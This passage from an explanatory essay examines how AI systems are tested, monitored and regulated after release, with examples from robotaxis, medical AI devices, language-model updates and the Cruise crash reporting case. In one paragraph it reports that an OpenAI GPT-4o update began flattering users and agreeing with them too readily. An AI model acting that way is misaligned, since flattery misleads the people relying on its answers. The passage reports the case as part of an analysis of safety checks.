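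The company can use a plan like this for repeated updates, but the plan works only as well as the tests it specifies. If each version's sensitivity may be up to two percentage points lower than the last version's, five updates could reduce it by ten points without failing a test. A plan should therefore require the company to compare every new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version the regulator reviewed.

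An update can also make a clinical trial out of date. MASAI tested Transpara 1.7, so a clinic that installs a later version is using a product the trial didn't test. The clinic can run both versions on the same stored mammograms to see whether they give high scores to the same cancers. But if the new version gives its top score to a larger share of women, radiologists will have more double readings to do, and the clinic can't learn from stored mammograms how the extra work will affect their attention.

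### When a supplier changes the model

A company that builds a product on another company's language model may not control when the model changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and June of that year. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A product that relied on that skill would have started failing without any change to its own code, though the result doesn't show that the model had become worse in general.

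Suppliers now commonly offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same, but they eventually retire these too. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Suppose a hospital's dosing assistant makes 100 recommendations a day. In 60 days, the hospital can run the replacement silently on 6,000 cases. If none of its recommendations is dangerous, that supports a claim that fewer than 1 in 2,000 would be. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 300 days.

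The hospital would also struggle to argue for unconditional improvement, because it usually doesn't know what the supplier changed. It can gain time by testing the replacement as soon as it is available, replaying stored cases, or negotiating a longer notice period. It could also run a model with published weights on its own computers, where nobody else can change or withdraw it, but the hospital would then have to maintain the system itself. If none of this provides enough evidence in time, the hospital should return the assistant to an earlier stage, with a pharmacist checking every dose.

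### What each check can catch

Regression tests run a new version on a fixed set of old cases, especially ones that earlier versions got wrong. They are quick and good at catching faults that return. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* explains that reused tests give a biased estimate of a modified program's reliability, because the earlier results influenced the changes. If a developer has fixed 50 known failures, the new version will probably pass those 50 tests, but that reveals little about failures nobody has found yet.

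The paper suggests running the old and new versions side by side on random inputs from real use, and having people check only the cases where they disagree. Suppose the old version of a dosing program makes fewer than 1 dangerous recommendation in 1,000. The hospital runs both versions on 10,000 cases, and they disagree on 200. Pharmacists examine those 200 and find none where the new version is dangerous and the old one was safe. The update therefore introduces dangerous recommendations in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. Errors that both versions make are already included in the old version's rate, so the new version's total rate is below 1.3 in 1,000. The confidence in this total is at least 90%, because it combines two 95% bounds.

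This saves a lot of checking when each case is separate. Like silent trials, it works less well for driving, because a different action changes the scene.

A partial release gives the new version to a few users first, as a bank's challenger model handles a small share of cases. It can reveal how people react, but it is slow to detect rare harms. Suppose an update doubles the rate at which a bank's payment agent sends money to the wrong account, from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The new version must handle about 90,000 payments for the bank to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. If the bank handles 100,000 payments a day and gives the new version 1% of them, that takes three months.

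Both methods can miss a problem that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update.

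Monitoring for drift continues after release and can catch changes that don't come from an update, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients. Tracking inputs and outputs gives the fastest warning. If an X-ray program that normally flags 12% of 200 films a day starts flagging 15%, a fairly strict alarm will probably go off within about nine days. The hospital then needs confirmed diagnoses to tell whether the patients are sicker or the program has become less accurate, and for missed cancers these can take a year. If the program misses more cancers but also flags more films without cancer, the share of flagged films may not change.

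*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes a slower problem called practical drift, in which staff gradually relax safeguards to get more out of a system. The paper's example is a plane that uses a neural network to steer itself along the runway. An airport might let it stray further from the centre line in good weather to save time. If nothing goes wrong, people may treat the wider limit as normal and relax another safeguard, although the risk has risen.

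Denney and Pai therefore recommend monitoring each safeguard as well as the accidents it should prevent. Each indicator needs a measure, a threshold and a set amount of use over which to count. For the plane, one indicator has a threshold of at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxiing operations. A leading indicator tracks how often the neural network fails to hand over control when it should. This approach works only if the engineers have identified the safeguards that matter.

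The operator can't link a change in any of these indicators to an update without knowing which version was running. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that records the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for each decision by a car's safety monitor. If a hospital or bank keeps only a monthly total, it can't tell whether an increase began with the new version or a week earlier.

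## Who checks the evidence, and who can stop a rollout?

Developers produce most of the evidence about their own systems. A developer usually chooses what to measure, holds the raw data and makes money if the system moves to the next stage. Its evidence can still be accurate, and few outsiders know the system well enough to collect better. But someone has to decide how to count doubtful cases, and the developer has a reason to count them in its own favor. In the IIHS study of Waymo, for example, leaving out the "maybe" cases would have cut the count from 64 crashes to 25.

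### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had passed through California's permit stages by August 2023, when the state's Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. On the night of 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and drove off. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise said its car couldn't have avoided her. The car stopped, but its software had classified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She suffered severe injuries.

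Cruise sent staff and contractors to the scene that night, where they took more than 100 photos and videos, including one of a trail of blood on the street, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). The next day the company met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless car permits. Cruise meant to show them the full video, but connection problems interrupted some showings, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. Staff preferred to let the "video speak for itself", according to Fortune (2024).

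NHTSA received the whole video that day. But the written report Cruise then filed, due within a day under federal rules, didn't describe what the car did after it first stopped. The ten-day report also left out the dragging, and Cruise didn't correct the record until the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Luu, who published a condensed version of the later investigation, writes that the DMV did so because Cruise hadn't disclosed that the car moved after the first impact and had played a video that showed only part of what happened. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Newsday reports that Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

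The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors and published its findings in January 2024. It criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators. It blamed a fixation on correcting early news stories that the Cruise car, not the human driver, had caused the accident (IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). But it concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*).

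NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise, which maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. The Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 (Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). In November 2024, Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal (2024)). The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says the company admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

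The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent. The firm was working for the companies under investigation and qualified its conclusion, but a company that settles a criminal case may admit more than a court would have found. Whatever the intent, regulators lacked an accurate report. A car that cannot detect a person trapped underneath it may drag the next person too, and the recall covered every car in the fleet. The DMV left these permits in place for three weeks, and its staged process allowed it to respond only to faults it heard about.

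The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the value of a permit. Suppose a permit is worth $100 million, and an honest report of a bad crash carries a 50% chance of losing it. If the company leaves out the worst detail, it loses the permit and pays a $2 million fine only if someone finds out. Omitting the detail is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 49%. A $100 million fine would lower that threshold to 25%. If an honest report carried only a 10% chance of losing the permit, because the regulator could impose a smaller restriction instead, the threshold would drop below 10% even with the $2 million fine. Regulators can therefore encourage honesty through their response to bad news as well as through penalties. This supports graded halt triggers, although a regulator that is too lenient will leave dangerous cars on the road.

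### California's new permit rules

California issues permits for autonomous vehicles in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted revised rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect at once and others would follow in stages. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* lists the rules as in force, but gives 1 July as the start date for the provisions on emergency response.

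An ordinary car must now complete 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before its maker can apply to test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before deployment. The table shows the required distance for each class of vehicle and the upper bound the rule of three gives for the rate of harmful events if none occur over that distance.

| Vehicle | Miles required at each testing stage | 95% upper bound after a clean record |
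|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 1 event in 3,300 miles |
| Ordinary car | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 miles |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 miles |

By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. The bound for an ordinary car is therefore about 16 times the human rate. A car with five times the human rate would have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car with ten times the rate would have a 15% chance. The rule also doesn't require the specified distance to be crash-free. In the first of the two testing stages, the record reflects the combined performance of the car and its safety driver.

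California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says that the DMV based its 50,000-mile testing requirement on the testing records of companies it had already approved. It describes the miles as "sufficient experience to apply" and says the DMV will not rely on them alone. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, despite research suggesting that proof of safety takes hundreds of millions. That criticism is weaker because the DMV does not treat the 50,000 miles as proof of safety.

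The distance is a reasonable condition for applying. A fault that appears on average once every 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of showing up in 50,000. The requirement also gives the DMV some operating data to compare with the company's claims, and it keeps out companies that have barely driven in California. Makers of ordinary cars must drive all the required miles in the state, because the DMV considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex. The burden is modest, since ten cars driving eight hours a day at 15 mph would finish a stage in six weeks.

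The larger decision depends on the safety case, which companies must now submit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the safety case must address at least 14 areas of safety. Before deployment, the DMV must also be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

During consultation, the DMV reduced what companies have to send. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company must describe its safety case and how the evidence supports it, but needn't submit all the evidence, which could be very long and technical. The department also dropped a proposal that companies send an updated safety case within ten business days of any material change. It can ask for more information and hire outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. These limits are sensible for an office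 that can't read everything, but they leave the DMV relying on a company's summary. In the Cruise case, the company's written summary omitted the most important fact.

The new reporting rules have a similar weakness. Companies no longer report every takeover by a test driver, only those that respond to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. The old count was a poor measure of safety, as the DMV says, but each company now decides which takeovers qualify. If a car turns in front of a cyclist while all its sensors and computers are working properly, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV could check by asking for video of a random sample of the takeovers a company left out.

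A company that changes its service may have to do more testing. Covington reports that any of seven specified changes, such as operating on different days, requires a modified permit and further mileage and documents. The DMV's 2025 proposal also listed new types of road and new areas, but not routine software updates. If such a rule had made Waymo drive another 50,000 miles with safety drivers before it carried passengers on freeways, the cars would have met about 100 construction zones, assuming for illustration one every 500 miles. That could have exposed a fault in recognising closed lanes only if the fault was common.

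The revised rules also give the DMV more options between doing nothing and revoking a permit. It can limit the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, which Waymo failed to do during San Francisco's power cut. From July, police officers can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. The DMV still relies on the company to report the notice, but hiding it is risky because the officer also knows about it.

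### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but harder to test because nobody has crash rates for careful and competent drivers alone. The Act doesn't set a test mileage.

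The British Act makes a company responsible for how its authorised vehicle drives, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving false safety information or withholding required information is a crime, and a more serious one if someone dies or is badly injured as a result. American prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law on false records, whereas the British Act has a specific offence that would cover an omission like the one in Cruise's reports.

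Government inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. This could make staff more willing to describe what went wrong, and the inspectors won't have to wait for the company's account. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so we can't yet tell whether it works better than California's.

### Recalls of medical devices

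Most American AI devices reach hospitals through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows the agency that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route doesn't require a prospective test on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls.

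Researchers matched 950 AI medical devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events, and 43% of those events came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for type of company, period of clearance and medical specialty. If companies recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that they recalled about 8% of devices without it.

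The 43% counts recalls rather than devices, and one device can have several. Recalled devices averaged three each, and 96.6% of all devices went a year without a recall. The researchers took each device's validation status from the FDA's public summaries, which may omit studies that companies did. They left out software fixes that companies didn't label as recalls, and they could follow devices cleared after 2022 for only a short time. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

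A recall is also an uncertain sign of poor quality. A company with many customers and a good complaints system will find faults that another company misses. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch devices too soon, but higher sales and closer monitoring could also explain at least part of the difference.

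A second study found a weaker link. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices, and companies recalled 43 of them. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall at any given time, but the 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. The two studies are not independent, because they cover much the same devices. Their counts of recalled devices differ, which suggests that the results depend on how researchers match the records.

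So an association is plausible, but neither study shows that validating a device would have prevented its recall. The causes of the recalls are a better argument for testing before sale. In the first study, 109 of the 182 events involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a trial in ordinary clinics might have found. Such a trial would have been less likely to find the physical hazards.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective testing or issue clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. The second option suits a device that seems useful but has little evidence behind it, because the company must produce that evidence to keep the device on the market. Stopping a device after clearance is slower. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Hospitals weren't necessarily still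 using faulty devices, because the FDA may leave a recall open while the company finishes its corrections.

### What outside checks would have caught

Publishing raw data lets outsiders apply one counting rule to every company. If Tesla published full crash descriptions and monthly mileage, researchers could count injuries the same way for its robotaxis and for human drivers, and check whether the crash rate rises after an update. But somebody has to examine the data. NHTSA had the full Cruise video before it received a written report that omitted the dragging. A regulator should therefore write its own description of each serious crash from the video and compare it with the company's.

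A registered protocol is a dated public plan that specifies the outcome, the sample and the pass mark before the results come in. It would expose a car company that extended its test after each death, or a trading firm that reported only ten of the 1,000 rules it had planned to test. Utah's published agreement with Doctronic partly served this purpose, because outsiders could see that the state later changed the first gate. Registration wouldn't have helped with Cruise, which wasn't reporting a planned trial.

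Independent replication showed that Epic's sepsis model performed worse than claimed. Researchers at Michigan could test it because their hospital had both the software and the patients' records. But they published three years after the model's release, when many hospitals were already using it. If a few hospitals had run the same test before the others bought the model, the others would have known about its missed cases and false alarms. Independent replication is harder for driverless cars, because only the company has the fleet.

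Incident reporting can reveal faults too rare for any one user to recognise. Suppose an assistant recommends a dangerous dose once a year in each of 200 hospitals. Staff at each hospital may treat it as an isolated mistake, but a national register would receive 200 similar reports. Measuring how often the fault occurs would also require data on how much people use the system and what share of incidents they report. The register also needs reports from sources other than the developer. If police, paramedics and hospitals had sent accounts of the Cruise crash directly to the DMV, the omission would probably have come to light sooner.

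### An independent driving test

Regulators could also test the car themselves or hire someone to do it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the University of Michigan, proposes such a test. The assessor only needs to observe how the car drives, not see inside the software.

The first part resembles a driving test for people. It covers skills such as reacting when another car cuts in, and it varies the distance and relative speed from case to case. Assessors sort the cases by how hard the car would have to brake, leave out the trivial and impossible ones, and sample the rest, choosing more of the harder cases. A car must avoid a collision in every sampled case to be certified in that skill.

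The certificate's confidence level depends on an assumption. In the worked example, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case has no hidden failure in the cases close to it. This isn't always true of learned systems, so the confidence level describes how well the tests cover the possible cases if the assumption holds, rather than giving a measured probability that the car is safe.

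The second part estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Dangerous events are rare, so the simulator makes them more frequent and then corrects for it. At each moment it picks the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash, makes that vehicle behave dangerously more often than it normally would, and leaves the others alone. The result of each run is then multiplied by

W = probability of these events in normal traffic ÷ probability in the simulator

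Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 encounters on real roads, but in 1 of 10 in the simulator. A thousand simulated encounters then include about 100 cut-ins. If the car crashes in five of them, each crash counts as 1/1,000 of a crash, because the simulator makes cut-ins 1,000 times as common. The estimated rate is therefore 5 crashes per million encounters. In ordinary simulated traffic, seeing five such crashes would take about a million encounters.

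This correction makes the estimate accurate for the simulated world, which may differ from the real one. Liu and colleagues calibrate their traffic to recordings of human driving and to research on the human errors that cause crashes. For example, a simulated driver may overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The simulator can produce only the kinds of danger that its designers included or allowed to emerge from its rules.

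The test could catch a car that makes poor decisions in traffic even though its sensors and software all work, before the public encounters it. It could also check a company's claims without relying on the company's logs. It probably wouldn't have caught the shortage of remote workers during San Francisco's power cut, which happened because hundreds of cars needed help at once.

It probably wouldn't have caught the Cruise fault either. The first part excludes unavoidable collisions, and Cruise said its car couldn't have avoided the pedestrian. The second part can include such a crash, but it mainly measures how often crashes happen, and the worst failure in San Francisco came after the car had hit her and stopped. Assessors could add a case in which a dummy ends up under the car, and fail any car that moves before someone has checked that the way is clear.
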